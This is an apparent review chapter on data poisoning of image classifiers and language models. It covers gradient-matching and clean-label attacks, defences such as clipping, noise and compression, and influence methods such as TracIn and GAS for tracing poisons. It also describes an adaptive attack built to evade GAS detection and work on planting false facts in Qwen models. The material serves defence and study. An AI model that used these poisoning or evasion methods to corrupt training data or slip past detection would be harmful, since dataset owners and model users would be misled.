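*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient matching to the pre-training of language models, so that the owner of a dataset could detect whether someone had trained a model on it. The target is a prompt of random tokens (words or parts of words) paired with a random response, instead of an image paired with a wrong label. The poisons are texts whose loss gradient points in the same direction as that of this secret pair.

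Tokens, unlike pixels, can't change gradually, so Bouaziz and colleagues represent each position in a poison as probabilities over the whole vocabulary. They give the network the average of the token representations, weighted by those probabilities. They adjust the probabilities to improve the alignment, then draw actual tokens from them. They prepare the poisons on a clean model and test them by training new models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch.

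The models learned the secret responses with less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned. Bouaziz and colleagues measured this by counting how often the correct response token was among a model's most likely predictions. For the largest model, the probability of matching so many tokens by chance was about $10^{-55}$. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change significantly. Poisons that only paired single tokens of the prompt with tokens of the response had a much weaker effect, so the result doesn't come from simple word associations. Adding the secret text itself to the training data worked best.

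The task is easier than clean-label image poisoning for two reasons. Ordinary text doesn't steer a model towards any particular answer to a random prompt, whereas thousands of clean bird photographs steer an image classifier towards the correct label for a target bird. The poisons also don't have to look normal. They are mostly gibberish, and a standard text-quality classifier flagged all of them.

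The secret's full text never appears in the training data, but the paper's example poison contains the secret's last two words, "Hop Walter", and repeats several others. With no limit on how the poisons may look, we would expect the optimisation to drift towards copying the target.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

If poisons work through their gradients, limiting those gradients should weaken the attack. Differentially private gradient descent, a training method developed for privacy, does this by clipping each example's gradient (shortening it if it exceeds a maximum length) and adding random noise to the result.

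The one-step formula predicts different effects for clipping and noise. Clipping limits how much one poison can contribute, but several poisons can make up for it. Noise has no preferred direction, so on average it neither strengthens nor weakens the drift towards the poison class. Only large noise can hide the drift, and it also hides what the model learns from the clean images.

Hong and colleagues tested feature-collision poisons by retraining already trained models, and their results match these predictions fairly well. With one poison and a simple linear model of shopping records, clipping alone cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. In one successful attack, the poison's gradient averaged 7.5 times the length of a clean example's. With clipping and a little noise, it was 1.1 times as long and the attack failed.

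When the attacker could add more poisons, clipping no longer prevented the attack. The success rate stayed above 94% at every setting, but the average number of poisons needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43. Adding enough noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy. That last result is little evidence of how poisoning works, since the model could hardly learn from any data, clean or poisoned.

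Networks trained from scratch show a similar trade-off. Geiping and colleagues had to add so much noise to bring the success rate of gradient matching below 15% that accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. Their experiment mainly tests the noise, because they clipped the gradient of each whole batch instead of each example, which leaves the poison's share of that gradient unchanged. An attacker who knew the noise level could also counter much of its effect by adding similar noise while preparing the poisons.

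*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports a smaller loss of accuracy for the same type of defence, which weakens all gradients. With 200 epochs of training, the attack's success rate fell from 45% to 2%, and the model's accuracy fell from 94.95% to 80.71%. With 40 epochs, accuracy fell by 22 points. EPIC, which removes particular gradients, brought the attack's success rate to a similar level but lowered accuracy by only a few points, so removing particular gradients reduced accuracy less than weakening all of them.

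These defences all change more than alignment. Clipping also slows learning from rare clean examples, and noise disrupts everything the network learns. A more specific experiment would remove only the part of each training step that lies along the adversarial gradient. A researcher could do this because they would know the target, unlike a defender. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) instead calculates theoretical limits on the weights that training can reach when an attacker controls a bounded number of examples.

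Chen and colleagues altered the images instead of the gradients. Compressing every training image as a JPEG cut the success rate of their attack from 90% to 0.07% but lowered accuracy from 92% to 84%. Using fewer colour levels cut the success rate to 2.5%, with accuracy at 89%, while a Gaussian blur had no effect. The attack therefore depends on fine pixel patterns that compression destroys. We would expect this if those patterns align the gradients, but Chen and colleagues did not measure the alignment after compression.

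## How can a wrong prediction be traced to particular training examples?

Someone investigating the error after training knows the target and the wrong label, which the victim didn't know during training. They can therefore compute the adversarial loss and look for the training examples that lowered it.

### Comparing training runs

The most direct method is to train again without the suspected examples. The influence of a group $G$ of training examples on the target is

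$$I(G)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(w_{-G})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(w)\big].$$

Here $w$ are the weights after training on all the data, $w_{-G}$ are the weights after training without $G$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random starts and batch orders. A positive influence means $G$ made the poison class more likely. The two sets of runs differ only in whether their data includes $G$, so the influence is a causal effect.

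Measuring the influence of every training example on a prediction, let alone every group of examples, would take far too many training runs, so researchers estimate it from the gradients of models they have already trained.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang estimate the effect of removing an example from the shape of the training loss around its minimum. Suppose the example $p$ gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training loss. The minimum shifts slightly, and at the new minimum the total gradient is again zero. For small $\varepsilon$ this gives

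$$H\,\Delta w+\varepsilon\,g_p\approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta w\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}g_p .$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the change in the weights, $g_p$ is the gradient of the loss on $p$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Removing $p$ corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/N$. Multiplying the resulting change by the adversarial gradient $g_{\text{adv}}$ gives

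$$I(p)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\,g_{\text{adv}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_p .$$

Without $H^{-1}$, this would be the gradient product for a single training step. The inverse Hessian amplifies directions in which the training loss curves only slightly. Moving the weights in those directions barely raises the total loss on the other examples, so one example can move them a long way.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, that training has reached its minimum, and that removing the example changes the weights only a little. Deep networks don't meet these conditions. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in a small convolutional network that had not converged. But the network had only 2,616 weights, and they retrained it from its existing weights rather than from scratch.

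The method traced an error clearly in a simpler model. Koh and Liang trained a classifier on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would return to hospital. They had removed all but four of the children from the data, and three of those four had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The problem wasn't obvious from the model's weights alone, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the feature for being a child.

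### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, divide the target's score among the training examples. Their method requires a penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$ on the final layer's weights $W$. When training has converged, the pull of this penalty exactly balances the gradients of the training examples, so $W$ is a weighted sum of their feature vectors. The target's score for class $c$ is then

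$$W_c\cdot\phi(x^t)=\sum_{i}\alpha_{i,c}\;\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x^t),\qquad \alpha_{i,c}=-\frac{1}{2\lambda N}\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial a_{i,c}},$$

where $a_{i,c}$ is the network's score for class $c$ on training example $i$. An example contributes a lot if its features resemble the target's and its loss is still sensitive to its score.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, refitting the final layer and computing the shares took less than a minute. The outputs rebuilt from the shares had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's actual outputs. The shares therefore add up correctly, but removing an example wouldn't necessarily remove its share, because retraining would change the other coefficients too. The method also can't measure how a poison moved the target through feature space, because it treats the features as fixed.

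### TracIn

TracIn tracks the target's loss during training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines the method's ideal form, in which an example's score is the total fall in the target's loss over all the steps that used it. If each step uses only one example, the scores of all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in that loss during training.

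Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide the effect of a step among the images in a batch. Garima and colleagues therefore use the first-order formula, in which each image contributes separately:

$$\text{TracIn}(p)=\sum_{k:\;p\in B_k}\frac{\eta_k}{b}\,\big\langle g_p(w_k),\,g_{\text{adv}}(w_k)\big\rangle .$$

Here $B_k$ is the batch at step $k$, $b$ is its size and $\eta_k$ is the step size. The formula assumes small steps and plain gradient descent. Other training algorithms need a modified version. On a network for handwritten digits, the formula's predictions for single steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss.

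Computing these products at every step is impractical, so the usual version computes and sums them only at a few saved sets of weights, called checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this can make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoints matters because the gradients are tiny after training has converged.

If a training set contains two near-copies of an image, TracIn attributes influence to both, even though removing one and retraining may change nothing because the other has the same effect. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage. But because TracIn doesn't estimate the effect of retraining, it may also attribute influence to an example that the model didn't need.

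### Why well-fitted poisons get low scores

All three estimators depend on the gradient of the loss on a training example, which shrinks as the network learns to fit that example. They therefore give low scores to poisons the network fits well, even if those poisons determine the target's label. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this effect a low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*.

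The penalty follows from the loss function. With two classes, let $f$ be the score for an example's labelled class and $q=1/(1+e^{-f})$ its probability. The loss is $\ell=-\log q$, and its derivative with respect to $f$ is $-(1-q)$. By the chain rule,

$$g_p=-(1-q)\,\nabla_w f(p), \qquad 1-q=1-e^{-\ell}\approx\ell \quad\text{when } \ell \text{ is small}.$$

The gradient therefore shrinks in proportion to the loss, unless $\nabla_w f(p)$ grows to compensate. With more than two classes, the gradient shrinks in the same way, because the vector of derivatives with respect to the scores has a length between $1-q$ and about $1.42(1-q)$.

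In the example below, $\nabla_w f$ has length 10 for both images and the adversarial gradient has length 1.

| | Poison | Clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of its own label | 0.9999 | 0.9 |
| Factor $1-q$ | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Cosine with the adversarial gradient | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Gradient product | 0.0009 | 0.05 |
| Product divided by both lengths | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The poison's gradient points almost exactly in the harmful direction, yet the clean image scores about 56 times as high as the poison. Dividing each score by the lengths of the gradients removes the factor $1-q$, after which the poison scores 18 times as high as the clean image.

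A well-fitted example has a small gradient, which reduces its estimated influence. It also adds little curvature, so the inverse Hessian in the influence function can partly offset this reduction. Suppose a single weight determines the poison's score and no clean example depends on that weight. Training with a small weight penalty has brought the weight to 9.2, which gives the poison's label a probability of 0.9999. The influence function predicts that removing the poison would lower the weight by 0.9, but retraining without the poison would lower it by 9.2, to zero.

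The prediction can be far less accurate for deep networks, whose Hessians often need damping, a constant added to make the matrix safe to invert. Koh and Liang used a constant of 0.01 for their convolutional network. With that much damping and 10,000 training examples, the predicted change in this example falls to about 0.000001.

Hammoudeh and Lowd correct the penalty by dividing every gradient by its length. For the checkpoint version of TracIn, this gives a score they call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

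$$\text{GAS}(p)=\sum_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{b}\,\cos\big(g_p(w_k),\,g_{\text{adv}}(w_k)\big).$$

Gradient matching increases the same cosine, but only for the poisons' total gradient, so a poison that contributes to the total but isn't well aligned itself could still get a low GAS score.

A layerwise version divides each layer's gradient by its length. In one network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half the length of the target's gradient, so they could hide a match in the layers between them.

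Normalising also means that GAS ignores the larger effect of longer gradients. It can rank suspect training examples, but it doesn't estimate how much the target's loss would change without them.

### A test with planted digits

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the estimators on an easy case. They trained networks to distinguish CIFAR-10 frogs from aeroplanes, using 10,000 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". These networks always classified other zeros as aeroplanes, whereas networks trained without the zeros classified them almost at random, getting 47.5% wrong. A good estimator should therefore rank the 150 planted zeros above the photographs when given a new zero.

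None of the standard estimators consistently ranked the digits in its top five. Influence functions gave the highest scores to frogs, which have the opposite label. The networks had learned the digits so well that the digits' typical loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs. TracIn did better than the estimators that use only the final weights because some of its checkpoints came from before the network had fitted the digits.

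After normalisation, the five top-ranked training examples were consistently digits for every estimator. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the full rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every planted example ranks above every clean one. Normalising increased this area by a factor of up to 25, and GAS scored highest.

Earlier tests were less likely to reveal the problem. Garima and colleagues changed a tenth of CIFAR-10's labels and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. TracIn ranked more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the top fifth, while the other two estimators ranked less than half of them there. But mislabelled images tend to have large losses during training, so a method that favours large losses finds them easily.

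Normalisation also helped to find influential groups among ordinary photographs. Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the training images ranked as most influential on a chosen test image, then retrained the model. On average, ranking by normalised scores led to at least as many errors on the test image as ranking by the original scores.

### Poisons in text and images

Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested two published attacks on single targets. The text attack added 50 poisoned examples to about 67,000 used to train RoBERTa, a transformer with 125 million weights, to judge whether a text is positive or negative. The image attack, Convex Polytope, placed 50 poisoned images among 25,000 CIFAR-10 images used to further train a pretrained network.

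Starting from a known target, they repeatedly removed the training examples with unusually high scores and retrained, until the model no longer assigned the target to the poison class.

| Attack | Score | Poisons removed | Clean data removed | Attack success before removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GAS | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% |
| Text | Layerwise GAS | 99.9% | 0.03% | 97.9% |
| Images | GAS | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% |
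| Images | Layerwise GAS | 58.6% | 0.03% | 77.9% |

The attacks' success rate afterwards was 0%, but only because the procedure doesn't stop until the prediction changes. The amount of clean data it removed is more informative. In the image attack, it removed about 33 poisons and only 5 clean images on average, and test accuracy didn't change. Against the same attack, the Deep k-NN filter had removed 4.3% of the clean data.

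The image result is weaker evidence than it seems, because retraining can change a prediction by chance and the procedure stops at the first success. A stricter test would retrain several times and compare the results with those from removing the same number of randomly chosen images. The study also didn't test gradient matching, whose poisons are harder to trace.

### Finding an unknown target

A defender usually doesn't know which input is the target. Hammoudeh and Lowd look for it by examining how the training examples' influence scores are distributed for each test input. An ordinary test image has many weak influences and few strong ones, while a target should have a group of training examples with exceptionally strong influence.

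For each test input, they compute the GAS score of every training example, subtract the median and divide by a measure of spread that outliers can't distort. They then rank the test inputs by their $\kappa$-th largest score. If $\kappa$ is 10, for example, an input ranks high only when at least ten training examples influence it unusually strongly. This should keep images that depend on one near-duplicate, like many of those Feldman and Zhang found, from ranking high.

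The method identified the target almost perfectly in the text attack. In the image attack, it ranked the target first in about three out of four trials. It can fail if there are fewer than $\kappa$ poisons, or so many (for instance, 10% of the data) that they no longer look unusual.

An attacker who knows about the method can try to evade it. Hammoudeh and Lowd modified Convex Polytope to lower the poisons' estimated GAS scores while still surrounding the target. The change slightly worsened the ranking of the poisons, from 0.73 to 0.68 on the precision-recall measure, and moved the target's average rank from 1.16 to 1.28. In three of the four class pairs, removing about 18% to 36% of the poisons was enough to restore the prediction.

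This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single attack built by the defence's own designers. Limited memory forced them to use fewer poisons and fewer substitute networks, which reduced the attack's success rate from 77.9% to 64.3%. The attacker also had to approximate GAS, because its exact value depends on a training run that hasn't happened yet. A better approximation might hide the poisons better.

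### Poisons that act together

A list of single-example scores can be misleading even if every score is exact, because a group's influence isn't always the sum of its members' influences. Poisons can be redundant, for example. In the kernel model with label noise, one poison has half the effect it would have without noise, and $m$ identical copies have $m/(m+1)$ of that noiseless effect. Ten copies therefore have 91% of it and nine have 90%, so removing one copy changes the prediction by less than 1% of the noiseless effect. The ten single influences add up to about 9% of the noiseless effect, which is a tenth of the group's real effect.

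The effect of one poison can also depend on another. In the two-dimensional example with poisons at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), the target between them is classified as a dog, but removing either poison changes the classification back to bird. Each poison, when removed alone, therefore appears responsible for the whole error, and adding their influences counts the error twice.

Influence functions do not capture either effect because they treat the response to removal as linear. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that removing a whole group of examples can move the weights too far for this approximation to be accurate. The paper adds second-order terms to account for interactions between examples. In linear models, these terms brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining.

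### Differentiating through training

More recent methods avoid the assumption that training has reached a minimum. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training example a weight in the loss, normally 1, and differentiates the loss on the target with respect to these weights, working backwards through every training step. The predicted effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of their derivatives with the sign reversed.

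MAGIC computes an exact derivative of the training run, provided that the random initialization and batch order stay fixed. It also requires training to be smooth, so that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivatives only slightly. Standard training often isn't smooth, so using MAGIC may require changing the training procedure. An earlier method, approximate unrolling, starts from the same step-by-step formula but estimates its terms.

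Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retrained with the same randomness. Their predictions of the test losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with two billion weights, the correlation was 0.97. As Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, their predictions got worse.

For a single target, the calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the network, and each further target adds to the total. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by measuring combinations of many predictions in each backward pass and estimating the individual influences from these. This could help a defender who has to check many possible targets.

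An exact derivative can still mispredict the effect of removing poisons. Random 1% subsets contain mostly ordinary images, whose removal changes each loss only a little, whereas poisons are chosen to have a large joint effect. In the one-weight example, the exact derivative also predicts a change of 0.9 when the actual change is 9.2. Another limitation is that MAGIC's predictions apply to one particular model, while an attack's success rate is an average over many random starts. Averaging the results over several training runs would address that difference but not the error from large changes.

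### Filtering by collective influence

The poisons' joint influence can also suggest what to look for before training. For models trained on image-text pairs, *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a first-order analysis to relate the total effect of a group of examples to how often their shared pattern occurs and whether their gradients reinforce each other.

TraceGuard uses existing image and text encoders to calculate six signs of a shared pattern, without computing these gradients. For example, it checks whether images that resemble each other have similar texts, how often a phrase recurs, and whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit its image's neighbours better. It then removes examples that rank high on several combinations of these signs.

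Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean data. In 13 of those configurations, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against models trained on the remaining data. Some adaptive attacks evaded TraceGuard, and TraceGuard also removed examples from datasets that contained no poisons.

These results support the idea that effective poisons often share a pattern, but they don't show which training examples caused a particular prediction. The six signs also aren't guaranteed to appear. Clean-label images with ordinary class labels have no unusual phrase to repeat, so the attacks on image classifiers would lack much of this evidence.

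### Removing the suspects and checking the prediction

An estimator can only identify training examples that may have caused the error. To find out whether they did, the investigator has to remove them and see whether the prediction changes.

In *Delta-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trace misclassifications to poisoned training examples for gradient matching and two backdoor attacks. They found that two leading estimators, EK-FAC and TRAK, often missed the poisons. Their method starts from one misclassified input, gives it a random label and alters the image, for example by blurring or rotating it. It then measures how each training example's influence changes. The poisons' influence fell consistently across many alterations, while that of clean images showed no clear trend. Retraining without the flagged examples removed the attacks more successfully than the other methods they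 tested.

Suspected examples may have contributed to the error even if retraining without them doesn't restore the correct prediction. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a random half of the poisons didn't stop a simple backdoor, but removing all of them did. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, note that a new model can learn the backdoor from poisons left in the data. In the Convex Polytope experiments, however, removing a fraction of the poisons was often enough. This difference fits the two kinds of group effect, since backdoor poisons can largely replace each other, while polytope poisons work together to surround the target.

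Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen examples without retraining from scratch. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of them on several attacks, including gradient matching, and gave each method the complete list of poisons. None removed the effects of all the attacks. In tests on changed labels and backdoors, *MUBox* (2025) also found that results varied widely with the type of attack.

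Approximate unlearning may leave the effect of the suspected training examples in the weights, so they may be responsible for a wrong prediction even if it persists afterward. If the prediction does change, they still may not have caused the error, since further training can disturb a fragile prediction for other reasons. Retraining from several random starts without the suspected examples, and comparing the results with retraining after removing random examples instead, gives much stronger evidence.

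Restoring the prediction also doesn't prove that every trace of the data is gone. Pawelczyk and colleagues added random noise to some training images, which barely affected the model's performance. They could still detect the noise afterwards because it correlated with the model's gradients with respect to those images.

Even a perfect retraining experiment identifies only the responsible data, not what they changed inside the network. In the dog-and-fish experiment the poison rotated the decision boundary, while in the small AlexNet the poisons moved the target in feature space. Training without the poisons gives the correct label in both cases, so retraining cannot distinguish them. TracIn gives slightly more detail, because its gradient product is a sum over weights and can be split by layer. This shows which layers' updates lowered the adversarial loss, but not which changes in the finished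 network are necessary for the error.

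## How can the route through the network be tested?

A poisoned network can misclassify the target because the decision boundary turned, because the target's representation (the list of activations it produces at a given layer) moved, or for both reasons. Measurements can describe how a poisoned model differs from a clean one, but to find out which difference causes the error, a researcher has to change part of the network and see whether the prediction changes.

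### Measuring the difference between two models

The angle between the clean and poisoned boundaries comes from the final layer's weights. With two classes and weight vectors $w_0$ and $w_1$, it is

$$\arccos\frac{w_0\cdot w_1}{\|w_0\|\,\|w_1\|}.$$

With more than two classes, each $w$ is the poison class's weight vector minus that of the target's own class. A large angle, such as the 23 degrees in last-layer training, is consistent with the boundary having rotated. It doesn't prove that the rotation caused the error, because the boundary may have rotated in directions that hardly affect the target's score.

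A projection shows the target as well as the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues projected 193 coordinates onto the plane that contains the line between the class centres and the perpendicular to the boundary.

Such a picture can hide movement. A displacement in a random direction typically keeps only about 10% of its length when projected from 193 dimensions to two, so a target that moved a long way can seem not to have moved. Plotting the clean and poisoned models together can also put points on the wrong side of the poisoned boundary. If the boundary turned, a plane that contains the perpendicular to the clean boundary usually doesn't contain the perpendicular to the poisoned one. Drawing a separate plane for each model fixes this, but then positions can't be compared between the two pictures.

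Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations for the same inputs, one input per row, with each column's average subtracted. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. But CKA is almost blind to a change in one input. Suppose a layer has a single activation, which is +1 for half of 10,000 images and −1 for the rest, and the two models disagree only on the target. Their CKA is still 0.9996. The target's nearest neighbours in each model are more informative, and Alparslan's study of tabular models used them for this purpose.

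A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on one layer's activations. One could train a probe at every layer of the poisoned model on clean images of the two classes, then apply the probes to the target. If the probes assign the target to the poison class from some layer onwards, its representation has probably moved. If every probe gives the correct label and only the network's final layer gives the wrong one, the poisoning more likely turned that layer's decision boundary.

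A probe may detect information that the network doesn't use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* urges care about what researchers conclude from finding information in activations. A probe can also miss information that the network does use. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) tests language models on adversarial content that reaches them through their tools. A linear probe failed in that study, but swapping activations at layers 48 and 64 between adversarial and harmless cases shifted the model's output.

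### Changing one part at a time

Each test below separates the two explanations differently. The last three are interventions.

| Test | Supports a turned boundary | Supports a moved representation |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between weights | The boundary turns far | The boundary barely turns |
| Projection | The boundary passes a stationary target | The target crosses a stationary boundary |
| Target's neighbours | They stay the same | They now come from the poison class |
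| Linear probes | All give the correct label | They give the poison class from some layer on |
| Freezing layers in training | The attack works when only the final layer trains | The attack works when the final layer is frozen |
| Putting the clean model's final layer on the poisoned features | The target returns to its own class | The target stays in the poison class |
| Patching the target's clean features into the poisoned model | The target stays in the poison class | The target returns to its own class |

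A freezing test shows which changes are enough to cause the error, but either route may be enough on its own. Shafahi and colleagues ran similar experiments, training only the last layer in some and the full network in others, but these also differed in network, learning rate and number of poisons.

Freezing a layer also changes the training being studied, because the other layers can learn to compensate. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained a ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 while keeping most of its blocks of layers at their random starting weights. Its error rate was 9.17%, compared with 8.54% when every layer trained. An attack that succeeds with a frozen final layer therefore shows that changes in the earlier layers can cause the misclassification, but those layers may play a different role when every layer trains.

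Layer replacement works on models that have finished training. Combining either final layer with either set of features gives four scores for the target. In this small example, a positive score means the poison class:

| | Clean features (−1, 0) | Poisoned features (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean final layer (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Poisoned final layer (1, 1) | −1 | +1 |

Neither change has any effect alone, but together they make the attack succeed. The earlier formula, which split the score's change into a boundary part and a target part, would attribute the whole increase of 2 to the boundary. An equally valid version, which changes the boundary first and then weights the target's movement by the new boundary, would attribute all of it to that movement. The increase in this case can't be attributed to the boundary or the representation alone, so a study should report all four scores.

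Activation patching runs the same input through two models and copies activations from one run into the other. In an ordinary layered network, copying the target's entire clean representation at layer 5 into the poisoned model has the same effect on the target as replacing layers 1 to 5 with the clean model's, so a successful patch doesn't single out layer 5. Patching single channels or comparing successive layers narrows down the location.

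Patching clean activations into the poisoned model tests whether they can remove the error, and patching poisoned activations into the clean model tests whether they can produce it. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) used patching in both directions to study signals that reveal whether a text was in a language model's training data, swapping activations between a base model and the same model after further training. On two sets of mathematics problems, the effect was not yet present at layer 8, and on one of them it emerged between layers 8 and 20.

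Even a patch that gives the expected answer may do so artificially. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes interventions whose results depend on later computation that doesn't occur when the model produces the same answer naturally. Researchers can't directly observe whether this has happened in real models.

### Networks with different starting weights

Replacement and patching rely on a given activation meaning the same thing in both models, which isn't the case for networks trained from different random weights. Channel 17 may respond to wings in one network and to grass in the other. Reordering a layer's channels doesn't change the network's output as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match.

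Zhang and colleagues trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on handwritten digits, then replaced the weights of one layer at a time without retraining. New random weights in any layer reduced accuracy to chance. But when they restored a layer's own starting weights instead, the network was sensitive only to the change in the first layer. The trained layers had adapted to the random values that the others started from, so a layer from an unrelated clean model could break the network for reasons that have nothing to do with poisoning.

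The simplest remedy is to train the clean and poisoned models from the same random weights, with the same batches in the same order. The models can still diverge, because an early difference in the gradients affects every later step, so researchers need to check that a combined network still classifies ordinary images correctly. They could also use clean images to fit a rotation from one model's feature space to the other's and apply it to the target's features, but the result would then reflect errors in the rotation as well as the effect of the poisons.

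A researcher can also run a test with only the poisoned network, by resetting its final layer and retraining that layer on clean data with the features frozen. If the model still assigns the target to the poison class, the poisoned features are enough to cause the error.

### Where networks store memorised examples

Researchers have used layer replacement and retraining to look for memorised training examples. Zhang and colleagues call a layer "ambient" if restoring its starting weights barely affects accuracy, and "critical" if doing so sharply reduces it. In plain convolutional networks, the critical layers were near the input. In residual networks (ResNets), whose connections let activations skip blocks of layers, they were spread throughout. How far a layer's weights had moved during training didn't clearly predict how critical it was, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting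 the angle between weights.

On CIFAR-10, resetting one block of a ResNet-152 raised the error rate from 8.54% to an average of 8.74%. Resetting all the ambient layers together raised it far more, although the network still worked reasonably well after some selections of about half the layers were reset. Testing one layer at a time can therefore miss what several layers do jointly. These experiments also measure average accuracy, and a block that changes the average by only 0.2 percentage points when reset could still decide the prediction for one target.

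*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* studies particular examples in networks trained with 10% of the labels randomised. Earlier studies had argued that the last few layers memorise mislabelled images, because probes could recover the wrong labels only from those layers. The paper's interventions contradict that view. Restoring the final layers to their weights from earlier in training barely reduced accuracy on the mislabelled images, even when the network had fitted fewer than 20% of them at that earlier point.

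The paper then reports the reset-and-retrain test, applied to one layer at a time for up to 20 epochs. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the reset layer had not trained on those images since its reset. The other layers therefore held enough information to reproduce the wrong labels. For the final layer, this is the result we would expect if the images' representations had moved.

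If the wrong labels had disappeared, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the reset layer could have stored them or retraining could have found a different solution. In one test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the mislabelled images passed 70% during retraining but ended below 10%. Losing the wrong labels is less ambiguous when the final layer is reset, because cross-entropy on frozen features has no suboptimal local minima.

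The memorised labels depended on fewer individual channels or weights. Removing an average of 5.1 was enough to change the prediction on a mislabelled image, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. These channels and weights were scattered across layers, in much the same places for both kinds of image. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) similarly reports that the important neurons for rare groups of images were spread over several early layers.

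These results make it plausible that a network can store an exception for one image mostly in the layers before the final one. But the networks were trained directly on about 5,000 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, so the most similar poisoning attack is one that adds a mislabelled copy of the target to the training data, not a clean-label attack.

### Language models trained on false data

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, traced the effects of corrupted training through a known circuit, a set of components that together perform one task. They used GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which copy information between words. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". In the original model, some heads copy the name "Rebecca" to the output, and others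 keep those heads from copying the repeated name "Mark".

Chhabra and colleagues trained the model further on sentences that ended with the repeated name. After five epochs, the correct name's average score minus the repeated name's fell from 3.55 to −11.06. They then copied each head's attention pattern, which determines the words it draws on, from the corrupted model into the original. The heads with the largest effects were mostly those already in the circuit. The heads that had copied the correct name now promoted the repeated one, and the heads that had guided them lost most of their influence.

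Both models came from the same pretrained weights, which largely avoids the alignment problem. But this experiment only patched the corrupted patterns into the original model, so it doesn't show whether restoring the original patterns would repair the corrupted model. The training also differed greatly from a single-target attack, which has to leave the same circuit working for nearly all other inputs. Here, every training sentence had the wrong ending because the aim was to reverse a whole task.

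*Layer of Truth* comes closer to changing individual answers. It reports on Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, that were trained further on texts about 52 facts. The share of texts that gave a false version, for instance that the fastest animal is the tiger, ranged from 10% to 100%. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the texts were false, 27–33% of the time when 50% were, and over 55% of the time when 90% or more were.

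To see where the answers changed, the study used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to the activations of each earlier layer. At each layer, the study then subtracted the false answer's score from the correct answer's. In the 36-layer model with 3 billion weights, trained only on false versions, the average difference stayed near zero through layer 27 and fell to −7.3 at layer 36. When 50% of the texts were false, it fell only to −1.5.

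The near-zero averages don't show that the earlier layers were unaffected, because they may hold information in a form that the output layer can't decode. The results also varied widely between facts. The model's preference for "zebra" over "okapi" reversed as early as layer 9, while its preference for "cheetah" over "tiger" lasted until about layer 26.

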